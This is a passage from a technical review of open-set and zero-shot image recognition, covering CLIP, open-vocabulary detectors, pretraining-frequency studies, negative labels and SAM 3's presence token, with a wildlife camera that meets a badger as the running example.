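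Those experiments used new classes that averaged between 7% and 16% of the target. The largest test used SUN397, a collection of photographs of places, with indoor scenes as known classes and outdoor scenes as new ones. Chaudhari and colleagues created the background shift by changing the mix of subtypes within each known class. They reported AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, as well as AUROC. AUPRC summarises what share of flagged inputs are really new as the threshold varies, and a random detector's AUPRC is about equal to the new class's share of the target.

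| Method on SUN397, new class about 7% | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| CoLOR | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Domain discriminator | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| PULSE | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| ARPL | 0.71 | 0.12 |

Without background shift, the domain discriminator scored 1.00 on both AUROC and AUPRC, so the shift caused its failure. Its AUROC under the shift was still fairly high, at 0.91, but its AUPRC shows how many false alarms come with a rare class. PULSE did poorly in a setting that violates its assumption about the known classes.

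CoLOR's lead was much smaller on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.77 against 0.76 for ARPL, and its AUPRC was 0.33 against 0.24 for the discriminator. Both AUPRC figures had standard deviations above 0.1. On Amazon reviews, where the new class was a product category and the shift was in sentiment, CoLOR's AUPRC was 0.54 against 0.51 for the best rival. Chaudhari and colleagues also varied the size of the new class on SUN397 and found that the other methods did significantly worse as it became rarer. This is a practical problem because a new species or disease is usually rare at first.

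The table sets out what each kind of learner needs. "Source" means labelled examples of the known classes.

| Data | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | None | None for detection in general |
| Source only | Known and unknown inputs never overlap | None in general; learnable with a large enough network if the possible inputs are finite |
| Source only | No overlap, plus a gap of known size or a smooth density with known constants | Non-uniform learnability; uniform if the known inputs also lie in a region of limited size |
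| Source and unlabelled target | Each known class looks the same as before, plus strong positivity or separability | Unlimited data determine the class shares and the correct classifier |
| Source and unlabelled target, with backgrounds recorded | One label-background combination is missing from the source, and each combination looks the same in both | The correct target probabilities follow from the shares of the combinations |
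| Source and unlabelled target | Known classes may drift, but only within what the source could contain, and the new class is separable from them | Unlimited data identify the new class; CoLOR's proven advantage with limited data covers a linear-Gaussian case |

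## How can a model name a class it was never trained to recognise?

The methods in the previous section can detect that a picture shows something new, but they can't name it. CoLOR, for instance, would set the badgers aside without identifying them as badgers. To name an animal, a system needs a link between how it looks in pictures and what people call it. For an unseen class, that link has to come from something other than labelled pictures.

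### Recognising an animal from its description

In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used descriptions to recognise animals for which they had no training images. The descriptions came from an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with different animals.

Their best-known method, direct attribute prediction, trains one classifier per attribute instead of one per animal. Every striped animal in the training set serves as an example of "striped", whatever its species. To recognise a new animal, the system needs only that animal's row in the table. It estimates the probability of each attribute in a picture and chooses the animal whose row fits best.

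Suppose that the classifiers give a picture a probability of 0.8 for a striped face, 0.1 for hooves and 0.3 for a bushy tail. The table describes a badger as having only the striped face, a wild boar only the hooves and a squirrel only the bushy tail. If the attributes are independent and equally common, the scores are

badger: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504
wild boar: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.014
squirrel: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.054

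and the system answers "badger". This works only if some training animals have striped faces. A camera system trained on deer and foxes alone could not learn that attribute, so its developers would need labelled pictures of other animals. Two species with identical rows would also be impossible to tell apart.

### Why mixing old and new classes proved harder

For years, researchers used almost only the strict form of zero-shot learning, in which the test includes no classes seen in training. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, tested the generalised form. They used about 30,000 pictures of 50 animals, 40 seen in training and 10 unseen, and let each method choose among all 50 names.

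The table includes two other methods. ConSE describes a picture by the known classes it resembles and picks the unseen class with the most similar description. SynC builds a new classifier for each unseen class from its attributes.

| Method | Unseen animals, 10 names | Unseen animals, 50 names | Seen animals, 50 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 51.1% | 2.4% | 77.9% |
| ConSE | 63.7% | 9.5% | 75.9% |
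| SynC | 73.4% | 0.4% | 81.0% |

SynC did best in the restricted test but worst of these three once the seen names were available. It still recognised the seen animals well, but it gave almost every unseen animal the name of a seen one. Chao and colleagues explain that the classifiers for seen classes were never trained with pictures of unseen classes as counterexamples, so they tend to score such pictures too high.

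Their remedy, calibrated stacking, subtracts a constant γ from the score of every seen class. If a badger picture scores 0.62 for "fox" and 0.55 for "badger", a γ of 0.10 lowers the fox score to 0.52 and the system correctly labels the picture "badger". The same γ also makes the system mislabel any picture of a fox whose fox score exceeds its badger score by less than 0.10. The best γ depends on how common unseen animals are, so Chao and colleagues plotted accuracy on seen classes against accuracy on unseen ones for every γ, and compared methods by the area under the curve.

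They also tested how much results would improve with better class descriptions. They used the typical visual features of each class's pictures as its ideal description. This did far better than attributes or word vectors, and they concluded that better class descriptions were vital to progress.

### How CLIP matches pictures with names

CLIP learns its class descriptions from pictures and text together, without a hand-made table of attributes or list of classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports training it from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

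CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into another list with the same number of entries. It treats each list as a vector and scales it to length one. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results then gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

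**Contrastive training.** Each training step uses a batch of N pictures and their N captions. CLIP computes the similarity of every picture to every caption and learns to make the true pairs more similar than the mismatched ones. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, set out the loss. For picture i, with s_ij for its similarity to caption j, it is

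−log( e^(s_ii/T) / Σ e^(s_ij/T) ), summed over the captions j.

This is the usual classification loss, with the captions in the batch as the classes. A corresponding term trains the model to match each caption to its own picture among the N pictures. The temperature T controls how much small differences in similarity count. The CLIP paper reports that contrastive training was much more efficient than training a model to predict captions.

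**Names as prompts.** To classify a picture, the user lists the possible names and puts each into a phrase such as "a photo of a badger". The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector. These vectors replace the final layer of an ordinary classifier, so the user can add a class by adding its name to the list.

**From similarities to probabilities.** CLIP multiplies each cosine by a scale, which is the same as dividing by the temperature, and applies softmax. Suppose a picture from the camera has cosines of 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20 with three prompts, and the scale is 100:

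| Name in the prompt | Cosine | Scaled | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badger | 0.28 | 28 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Fox | 0.24 | 24 | e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Deer | 0.20 | 20 | e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

With a scale of 1, the same cosines would give "badger" a probability of only 0.35. The large scale also makes the result sensitive to wording. If another phrase for the badger lowered its cosine from 0.28 to 0.25, its probability would fall to about 0.73. Users therefore often average over many phrasings, and one common set has 80. As with any softmax, the probabilities are relative only to the names on the list.

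In this procedure, CLIP uses its text encoder to score both "deer" and "badger", and neither has a classifier trained on labelled pictures. CLIP therefore avoids the particular imbalance that Chao and colleagues found, but it can still favour one name over another if that name appeared far more often in its pretraining data.

### From whole pictures to objects

An object detector locates and classifies each object in an image. Many detectors propose regions that may contain an object, compute features for each region and use a final layer to score a fixed set of classes. Open-vocabulary detectors replace that layer with a comparison between the region features and text vectors for class names, so the user can supply new names, such as "badger".

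Two detectors from 2021 make the region features comparable with text in different ways. OVR-CNN first learns from captioned pictures to connect parts of an image with words, then learns to locate objects from a smaller set of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects of some classes. ViLD trains its detector to produce features for each region that resemble the vector CLIP's image encoder gives for that region cropped out as a separate picture. The detector's features can then be compared with CLIP's text vectors, without running CLIP on every crop when the detector is in use.

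Both methods learn to draw boxes from a limited list of classes. Later detectors, such as GLIP and Grounding DINO, train on text phrases and boxes together. A caption such as "a badger beside a fallen tree" provides two phrases, each linked to a region of the image. The detector combines the text with the image before it predicts boxes, so the phrase can influence where the boxes go.

Researchers testing these detectors distinguish **base classes**, which have labelled boxes in training, from **novel classes**, which have none. They often create the split by hiding the boxes for some classes in an existing dataset. On LVIS, a detection dataset with more than 1,000 classes, they usually hide the boxes for the rare ones. A novel class may still have appeared in captions or in CLIP's pretraining data.

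Training on phrases makes the split between seen and unseen classes harder to maintain. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) reports a zero-shot mask AP of 48.8 on LVIS, against 38.5 for the best earlier system. Mask AP measures how well a system finds and outlines objects. But the high-quality part of SAM 3's training data contains 4 million different phrases, which probably include many LVIS classes. "Zero-shot" here can therefore mean that the model did not train on LVIS itself, even if it trained on outlines of the same kinds of object. The score also averages over common and rare classes, so it doesn't show how well the system finds the rare ones.

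### How often did the model meet the "unseen" class?

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known challenge to the word "zero-shot" in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly class names and nouns, from 27 tests of image recognition, retrieval and generation, and counted how often each occurs in five pretraining datasets. The largest dataset, LAION-400M, has about 400 million image-text pairs.

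A pair counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model found the concept in the picture. Both checks matter because captions on the web often describe something that isn't in the picture. In the four datasets used to train the CLIP models, the picture and caption shared no concept in between 5% and 36% of pairs. Udandarao and colleagues chose a tagging model partly because even strong open-vocabulary detectors did poorly on fine-grained classes.

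They compared the counts with the results of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. The relationship was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency came with a roughly constant gain in performance. The table gives average classification accuracy by the number of matching pairs.

| Pretraining data and model | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
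| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

For the largest model, a thousandfold increase in frequency goes with a gain of 18 points, or about 6 points per tenfold increase. For the smallest dataset, the gain is about 10 points per tenfold increase, from a much lower starting point.

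Udandarao and colleagues tested whether the log-linear pattern arises because common concepts have more pretraining pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. They removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test data from a set of 200 million. A model trained on the rest was less accurate but showed the same pattern. A model trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts also showed it.

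These checks do not rule out that rare concepts are also harder to recognise. Many of the rarest are bird species or aircraft types, which are difficult to tell apart however many pictures a model has seen. The study also compares different concepts rather than adding pictures of a single concept and measuring the change, so the 6 points do not predict the effect of ten times as many badger pictures.

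A concept in the zero column may still appear in the training data, because the researchers set the tagging model to avoid false matches, even if that meant missing real ones. LAION's 400 million pairs may well include some pictures of these concepts, so the larger LAION model may not be naming classes it has never met when it recognises them about 60% of the time. CC-3M has only about 3 million pairs, so a zero there is more likely to be a true absence. Accuracy on those concepts is only 5.1%, against 13.9% for concepts with one to ten matches.

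### A test made of rare classes

Udandarao and colleagues then built Let It Wag!, a test set of 130,000 pictures of 290 rare concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Half the concepts have fewer than 100 matching pairs in LAION-400M. The table compares some of the 40 CLIP-style models they tested.

| Model | Pretraining data | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool | 57.8% | 21.0% |
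| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 80.1% | 63.5% |
| SO400M | WebLI | 83.4% | 67.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp, filtered | 83.4% | 71.9% |

In the paper's text, the loss relative to ImageNet is up to 20 points, but in its full results it is up to 37. Better models lose less, and the best loses under 12. The models in the last two rows have the same ImageNet accuracy but differ by almost 5 points on the rare concepts, so a standard benchmark score does not fully predict performance on rare classes. Rarity may not be the only cause of the gap to ImageNet, because the two tests also differ in their number of classes and proportion of lookalikes.

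The benchmark is still in use. For example, *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) evaluates a new way to select pretraining data partly on it.

### Replies and follow-ups

Captions may use one name for a class far more often than another. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, asked a language model for synonyms of each class name, searched the captions for all of them and used a second language model to discard false matches, such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". They also found that accuracy rises with how often a class appears in the captions. CLIP models with 60% to 80% accuracy on ImageNet overall score below 10% on more than ten of its classes, including the night snake.

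Their simplest remedy is to use the most frequent synonym in the prompt. "ATM" is ten times as common as "cash machine" in the LAION captions, and CLIP recognises the machine better under that name. Across nine benchmarks, this change worked better than prompts written by people and prompts with descriptions added by a language model. CLIP therefore fails on some rare names because it doesn't connect them to pictures it can already recognise. A user of the wildlife camera should try "badger" before *Meles meles*.

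In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet's classes depends less on class frequency than that of ordinary supervised classifiers, and that the dependence weakens as the pretraining data grow. This appears to conflict with the result from Udandarao and colleagues, but the two are compatible because the latter averaged many concepts within each frequency range, which shows the trend but hides the variation around it. Frequency can predict the average accuracy across many rare classes well but predict accuracy on any one of them poorly.

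Wen and colleagues trace part of CLIP's advantage to its training task. Each batch contains only some of the classes, so the model does not always have to distinguish a rare animal from every common one. When they trained an ordinary classifier against a random subset of classes at each step, its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple captions.

They also removed classes from the training set, to test what a count of existing data cannot. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the remaining image-text pairs, fewer than half a million, failed on the missing classes. When they gave the model a frozen text encoder from a fully trained CLIP, it recognised those classes much better, although its image encoder had not trained on pictures of them. The text encoder had learned in pretraining how the names of these classes relate to other names and to pictures.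 In a related experiment, a text encoder trained only on text made CLIP's performance worse, so familiarity with the words was not enough.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations

A model might need fewer examples if it could combine concepts it has already learned, such as "badger" and "sofa". Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested this with captions and photographs whose objects all occurred in the pretraining data, but never all together. Given a caption, CLIP found the matching photograph about as well for these new combinations as for familiar ones.

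The frequencies of the separate objects predicted the model's success. Wiedemer and colleagues combined these frequencies with a geometric mean, so a single rare object lowers the combined value. If "badger" occurs 100 times and "sofa" a million times, the mean is √(100 × 1,000,000) = 10,000. If "badger" occurs only once, the mean falls to 1,000. Collecting the first few hundred pictures of badgers would help more than collecting more pictures of sofas.

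Qu and Xie found that CLIP is less accurate at naming an object when it appears with an unusual companion. They measured how much more often two words share a caption than expected from their separate frequencies. They generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with some other thing, and tested whether CLIP could name the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the least usual 5% of pairs than for the most usual 5%. Pasting a small picture of an unusual companion into real photographs produced a gap of 10 points. A much larger model reduced the gap on the generated pictures only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

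The results may conflict because the tasks differ. In Wiedemer's test the caption names the objects, so both the badger and the sofa help CLIP find the right photograph. In Qu and Xie's test the prompt names only one object, and the other is a distraction. A wildlife camera is closer to the second case because the rangers ask only which animal is present. A badger may be harder to name beside an abandoned sofa than beside a tree.

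### Three meanings of "unseen"

Researchers call a class unseen in at least three situations, which give a model very different chances of naming it.

| Meaning | What pretraining could contain | Example at the camera |
|---|---|---|
| The class has no labels | Pictures and captions of the class, but no labels or boxes in the required form | A badger |
| The class is absent from pretraining | Nothing about the class, although pictures of it existed | A beetle known only from one museum's unpublished photographs |
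| The class did not exist at training time | Nothing, whatever the developers had collected | A forestry robot that goes on sale next year |

Hiding the boxes of novel classes tests only how a model handles missing labels, since its pretraining data may have included those classes. This problem predates CLIP. Chao and colleagues computed their image features with a network already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labelled classes, which include many animals, so that training may have included labelled pictures of some of their unseen animals.

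To show that a class is absent from pretraining, researchers need access to the data and a reliable way to search them, and developers often publish neither. Wen and colleagues' removal of classes is a cleaner test, but they ran it on a small dataset. It also no longer tests absence when the model uses a text encoder that has learned about the missing classes elsewhere.

A test set of recent images can still contain old classes. Udandarao and colleagues collected the Let It Wag! images from pages dated after January 2023 to reduce overlap with pretraining data, but the classes include tropical kingbirds, which existed long before then. A test of classes that did not exist at training time must use things that people invented, discovered or first named after the model's cutoff.

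CLIP returns a similarity score for any text, including a newly coined name, but its training has not linked that name to the right pictures. If a manufacturer calls its new robot the Badger, the name could even mislead, because CLIP will match it to pictures of the animal. A description such as "a yellow four-wheeled robot carrying logs" may work better. It uses words that appeared in CLIP's training, and Wiedemer's results give some reason to expect that CLIP can combine familiar objects. Those results cover only objects, however, and Wiedemer and colleagues caution that matching several attributes to several objects may be less predictable.

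## What happens when the right name is not on the list?

If the rangers give CLIP a list that contains only "deer" and "fox", it will label the badger as one or the other, even if it learned what badgers look like from thousands of captioned pictures. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that such a list, or query set, brings back the closed-set assumption, because whoever writes it assumes that every picture will match one of its names.

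Miller and colleagues define a class as unknown if it is missing from the list, regardless of what the model has learned. A badger is therefore unknown until someone adds "badger" to the list. They were responding to the view that training on internet-scale data had already solved the open-set problem.

The model's confidence may not show that the right name is missing. In the earlier example, the badger picture had cosine similarities of 0.28 with "badger", 0.24 with "fox" and 0.20 with "deer". Without "badger" on the list, CLIP gives "fox" a probability of 98%.

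### Testing every picture twice

To measure the problem, Miller and colleagues ran each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures through a model twice. In the first run, the query set contained all 1,000 class names, and they recorded which answers were correct. In the second, they removed the correct name and left the other 999, so every answer was wrong. They call these wrong answers open-set errors.

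A good uncertainty score would let a user keep the correct answers from the first run and reject the errors from the second. For a given threshold,

precision = correct answers accepted / (correct answers accepted + open-set errors accepted)

recall = correct answers accepted / all correct answers.

CLIP named 31,023 pictures (62.1%) correctly in the first run and made 50,000 open-set errors in the second. A softmax threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers raised precision only from 38.3% to 46.2% and still let through about 69% of the errors. A threshold strict enough for 95% precision kept 3.4% of the correct answers, or about 1,050 pictures.

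The other five classifiers had similar problems. LanguageBind, the most accurate at 78.5%, had 58.4% precision at 95% recall and kept 11.1% of its correct answers at 95% precision. All six models date from 2021 to 2023, so these figures are a historical baseline for later methods.

The test is harsh in some ways. Half of its inputs have no correct name on the list, which would be unusual for most users. If only 10% of inputs were unknown and CLIP accepted the same shares of correct answers and errors, its precision would be about 89%. Removing one name from ImageNet also tends to leave close relatives, so when one breed of terrier is removed, the list still has many others. Some of the errors may be defensible, since "mouse" counts as an error for a picture of a desk labelled "keyboard" even if a mouse is visible. The test is also lenient in one way, because its precision ignores the 18,977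 pictures that CLIP misnamed with the full list.

Miller and colleagues also tested seven open-vocabulary object detectors on 4,952 pictures from COCO, a dataset with 80 labelled classes. For each picture in the second run, they took the names of all its labelled objects off the list. The detectors made between about 113,000 and 1.5 million open-set errors.

These totals reflect the detectors' settings more than their quality. Two are exactly 300 per picture and two are exactly 100, which suggests that those four detectors returned as many boxes as their settings allowed. Miller and colleagues set no minimum score, and they warn against judging detectors by counts alone because a user could discard low-scoring errors. But the scores did not separate errors from correct boxes well. At 95% recall, the best detector had a precision of 21.9%, so about four in five of the boxes it kept were errors.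 Six of the seven detectors had a "background" entry or an empty class to absorb such objects.

### Thresholds, random words and longer lists

In this example, softmax hides the difference between 0.28 and 0.24, but a threshold of 0.26 on the cosine itself would reject the badger when its name is missing. On ImageNet, however, raw cosine similarity did worse than softmax for all five models on which Miller and colleagues compared the two. For CLIP, its AUROC was 0.722, against 0.797 for softmax, and at 95% precision it kept only 0.1% of the correct answers.

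A likely reason is that the cosine of a correct match varies from picture to picture. A clear photograph of a fox might have a cosine of 0.30 with "fox" and a blurred one 0.22, so a threshold of 0.26 would reject the blurred fox along with the badger. Softmax compares names within one picture, which removes much of this variation.

Another remedy is to add extra options to the list. Miller and colleagues added random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl", and rejected any picture whose best match was one of them. With 2,500 strings, ImageBind's open-set errors fell from 50,000 to 22,872, but its accuracy also fell, from 76.8% to 68.4%, because some pictures of known classes matched a string best. Its precision at 95% recall rose from 52.8% to 66.1%.

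CLIP gained less. The strings removed almost 15,000 of its errors, but the share of correct answers it kept at 95% precision fell from 3.4% to 1.6%. For some models, the strings mostly removed low-confidence errors that a threshold would have rejected anyway.

Adding random vectors, drawn to resemble the text vectors of real names, had less predictable effects. With 2,500 of them, SigLIP made only 2,258 open-set errors, and its precision at 95% recall was 83.9%, the highest of any classifier. But its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 21.1%. Recall doesn't reflect this loss because it counts only the answers that are still correct after the vectors are added. In an extreme case, the detector Detic reached perfect precision and recall with 100 random vectors, but its correct detections had fallen from 14,670 to 371. Precision and recall in this test therefore need to be read alongside ordinary accuracy.

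Adding missing names to the list can prevent some errors, but adding too many can cause others. Miller and colleagues extended ImageNet's list with names from WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning. They chose names related to the existing classes but left out the closest ones. As the list grew, the classifiers became less accurate and worse at rejecting pictures whose name was missing. Each added name is another possible wrong answer for every picture. It makes sense for the rangers to add "badger", but if they added every mammal in the dictionary, the classifier could label as jackals some foxes it now identifies correctly.

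### Negative labels

Adding names does less harm if the model doesn't have to choose correctly among them. Negative labels are words for things outside the known classes. A match with any of them counts as evidence for "unknown", so it doesn't matter whether the badger matches "otter" or "skunk".

NegLabel, the method that most recent work builds on, scores a picture by the share of its total similarity that falls on the known names:

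score = Σ_known e^(scaled similarity) / ( Σ_known e^(scaled similarity) + Σ_negative e^(scaled similarity) ).

The badger picture has scaled similarities of 24 with "fox" and 20 with "deer". If the only negative label is "otter", with a similarity of 25, dividing every term by e²⁴ gives a score of 1.018 / (1.018 + 2.718), or 0.27, so the system would probably reject the picture. If the only negative label were "wheelbarrow", with a similarity of 15, the score would be above 0.999. The method can work without the right name, but only if a negative label matches the picture better than "fox" does.

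This makes the choice of words important. NegLabel searches WordNet and keeps the words least similar to the known names. The filter removes words such as "vixen", which real foxes would match instead of "fox", but it may also remove "otter". *NegAS* (2026) applies a similar filter to object detection. It prompts a language model for candidate labels and discards those, such as "school bus" and "sofa", that are too close to the known classes.

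*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions, with ImageNet's classes as the known ones. The table gives FPR@95 (lower is better). The second column is for MCM, a score that applies softmax to the known names alone.

| Unknown pictures | Known names only | NegLabel, WordNet | NegLabel, common English words | Peng and colleagues, WordNet |
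|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 32.2% | 1.9% | 65.4% | 1.8% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 38.8% | 20.5% | 24.2% | 16.9% |
| Places | 46.2% | 35.6% | 34.8% | 32.1% |
| Textures | 58.5% | 43.6% | 67.8% | 38.7% |
| Average | 43.9% | 25.4% | 48.1% | 22.4% |

With WordNet, NegLabel almost eliminated errors on iNaturalist. With a list of common English words, it did worse on iNaturalist than a method with no negative labels, probably because WordNet contains far more species names. The choice of list hardly affected the results for scenes and places, which have common names. The success of negative labels on a benchmark therefore depends partly on whether the word list happens to cover the kinds of unknowns in it.

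Peng and colleagues argue that distance between words does not reliably show which ones are truly negative. They treat the word list as a mixture of words related to the known classes and words unrelated to them, and subtract the related part, as in positive-unlabelled learning. Suppose the words on the list have an average weight of 3 for some picture, words related to the known classes average 4, and half the list is related. The unrelated words must then average (3 − 0.5 × 4) / 0.5 = 2. The method estimates the weight of related words by adding a little noise to the vectors of the known names.

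The share of related words is a guess, because estimating it would require labelled examples. Peng and colleagues set it to one half and report that results are stable over a wide range of values. The method improves on NegLabel's average by three points, which is small next to the effect of changing the word list.

Other researchers use pictures to choose the words. NegLabel selects negatives by comparing words with words, although the finished detector compares pictures with words. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) criticizes this inconsistency. *TINS* (2026) picks the WordNet entries furthest from the average picture of each known class, then keeps learning negatives while the system is in use. Both steps need more than a list of names, and the camera's owner would first have to supply pictures of deer and foxes.

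A system can also learn its negative prompts through training, and these need not correspond to real words. In a comparison by Peng and colleagues, the best trained method, NegPrompt, had an average FPR@95 of 23.0%, about the same as their own training-free method. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger advantage for trained prompts. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the unknowns, its trained prompts had an AUROC of 0.897, against 0.776 for NegLabel and 0.840 for the plain energy score. With house numbers as the unknowns, NegLabel did better than energy, at 0.932 to 0.882. The CIFAR-10 photographs are probably closer to the known classes than house numbers are, so these results fit the concern that negatives far from the known classes miss unknowns that are close to those classes.

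*ClusterMine* (2025) reports that mining negative labels brought no improvement, even with a large collection of words, and that NegLabel's practice of splitting the negatives into groups and averaging the scores lowered AUROC. Peng and colleagues found clear gains with a similar kind of word list and a smaller CLIP model. A stronger model may gain less from negative labels, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

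Near unknowns remain the hardest case. Rozumnyi and colleagues built their test from 655 mislabelled ImageNet pictures that had passed the original human checks but show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled "electric ray". More than half show a close relative of the class on the label, such as another breed or a species of the same genus. The researchers tried ordinary classifiers and CLIP-style models, including versions with negative labels from WordNet or a language model. No combination got its FPR@95 below 51%.

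Negative labels also help when known classes drift. Peng and colleagues replaced the known photographs with drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The average FPR@95 of the score based on known names alone rose to 76.7%, while NegLabel's was 20.6%. A drawing of a fox matches every word less well than a photograph does, but it still matches "fox" better than it matches most negative labels. However, the test resets the threshold to accept 95% of the renditions, so it does not show what would happen if the rangers kept a threshold chosen on photographs.

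### Searching for one phrase at a time

SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, avoids forcing a choice between names. The user gives it a short phrase such as "striped cat", and it outlines every matching object in a picture or video. If nothing matches, it can return nothing. It checks each phrase separately, so it can reject both "fox" and "deer" when the animal is a badger.

The difficulty is to recognise that nothing matches. Carion and colleagues argue that this conflicts with locating objects, because recognising an object often requires context from the whole picture, while finding its edges requires local detail. SAM 3 therefore has a separate presence token, a learned vector whose only task is to estimate whether the phrase applies to anything in the picture. The final score for each candidate is a product:

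p(candidate matches "fox") = p("fox" is in the picture) × p(candidate matches "fox", given that a fox is in the picture).

Suppose SAM 3 is asked to find a fox in an image that shows a badger but no fox. The badger may still be the best match, with a probability of 0.9 on the assumption that a fox is present. SAM 3 multiplies this by the presence score, which estimates how likely it is that the image contains a fox at all. If the presence score is 0.1, the product is 0.09, and a threshold of 0.5 rejects the badger. If the presence score is 0.8, the product is 0.72, and SAM 3 outlines the badger as a fox. All candidates share the presence score, so a mistake in it affects every one of them.

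SAM 3 learned during training when to return nothing. In the high-quality part of its training data, about 88% of the picture-phrase pairs are negative, meaning the phrase describes nothing in the picture. Many are hard negatives, for which an earlier version of the model had wrongly outlined something. For example, a picture of a badger might be paired with "fox".

Carion and colleagues measured the effect of both ideas in shorter training runs. They scored judgments of whether the object was present with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no answers and 0 for chance. They scored the outlines with an F1 score on pictures that contain the object. The combined score is roughly the product of the two.

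| Version | Presence | Outlines | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without presence token | 0.77 | 65.4 | 50.7 |
| With presence token | 0.82 | 63.4 | 52.2 |
| No hard negatives | 0.44 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| 5 hard negatives per picture | 0.62 | 62.9 | 39.4 |
| 30 hard negatives per picture | 0.68 | 62.8 | 43.0 |

The first two rows come from a different experiment than the last three, so rows should be compared only within each group. Hard negatives helped much more than the presence token, almost entirely by improving judgements of whether the object was present. The presence token also improved those judgements, but the outlines became two points worse. The training data therefore seem to matter more than the new component.

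On the developers' own benchmark, the full SAM 3 model had a combined score of 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the strongest earlier system and an estimated 72.8 for people. The combined score rose by about 7 points when Carion and colleagues replaced SAM 3's presence score with one from a separate language model trained to check SAM 3's output, so SAM 3's own judgement of presence accounts for a large part of the remaining gap with people.

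The ten-point lead in mask AP on LVIS mentioned earlier is weak evidence about this judgement, because AP depends on how a system ranks its detections and does not require it to choose a threshold. On the combined score, with a fixed threshold of 0.5, SAM 3's lead on LVIS was much smaller. It scored 37.2, and a detector called LLMDet scored 35.1.

A long list can still produce many false detections, even when the system is asked about one phrase at a time. If SAM 3 wrongly found an absent object for 1% of phrases, a user who tried 1,000 phrases on each picture would get about ten false detections per picture. If the rangers search only for "deer" and "fox", a correct system returns nothing for a badger, just as it does for an empty meadow. They could also search for "animal" and inspect any animal that SAM 3 identifies as neither a deer nor a fox. This needs no list of other species, but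 it relies on accurate answers to all three searches.

Carion and colleagues state that SAM 3 struggles with specialised concepts outside its training domains, such as aircraft types and medical terms, especially in unusual kinds of image such as thermal pictures. It might therefore need further training before it is used with a night camera that records heat. The model also accepts only simple noun phrases with one or two attributes. For longer requests, Carion and colleagues connected it to a multimodal language model, which reads text and images and writes text. The language model proposes phrases, checks the outlines that SAM 3 returns and tries again if they look wrong.

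### Do models that answer in free text escape the problem?

A multimodal language model does not need a query set. It can answer "What animal is this?" with "a badger" even if nobody listed that name. This removes the constraint that Miller and colleagues identified, but the user's question can bring it back by offering a fixed set of answers or by assuming that something is in the picture.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses the MM-UPD benchmark, which separates three kinds of unanswerable multiple-choice question. The correct answer may be missing from the options, as when the rangers show a badger and ask "deer or fox?". The options may not fit the question, such as a list of colours for a question about species. The picture may not fit the question, such as an empty meadow for a question about a deer's antlers. In the missing-answer case, which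 closely resembles the second run in Miller's test, a model that could have named the badger unprompted may still choose "fox".

Questions with a false premise offer no list, but they assume that an object is present. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) distinguishes them from direct questions about presence, such as "Is there a fox in the picture?" To answer "What is the fox eating?" correctly, a model must notice without being asked that there is no fox. This is harder when someone has removed the object from the picture, because the rest of the scene still suggests that it should be there. *MMOOC* (2026) adds questions about false attributes, such as the colour of a bareheaded man's hat.

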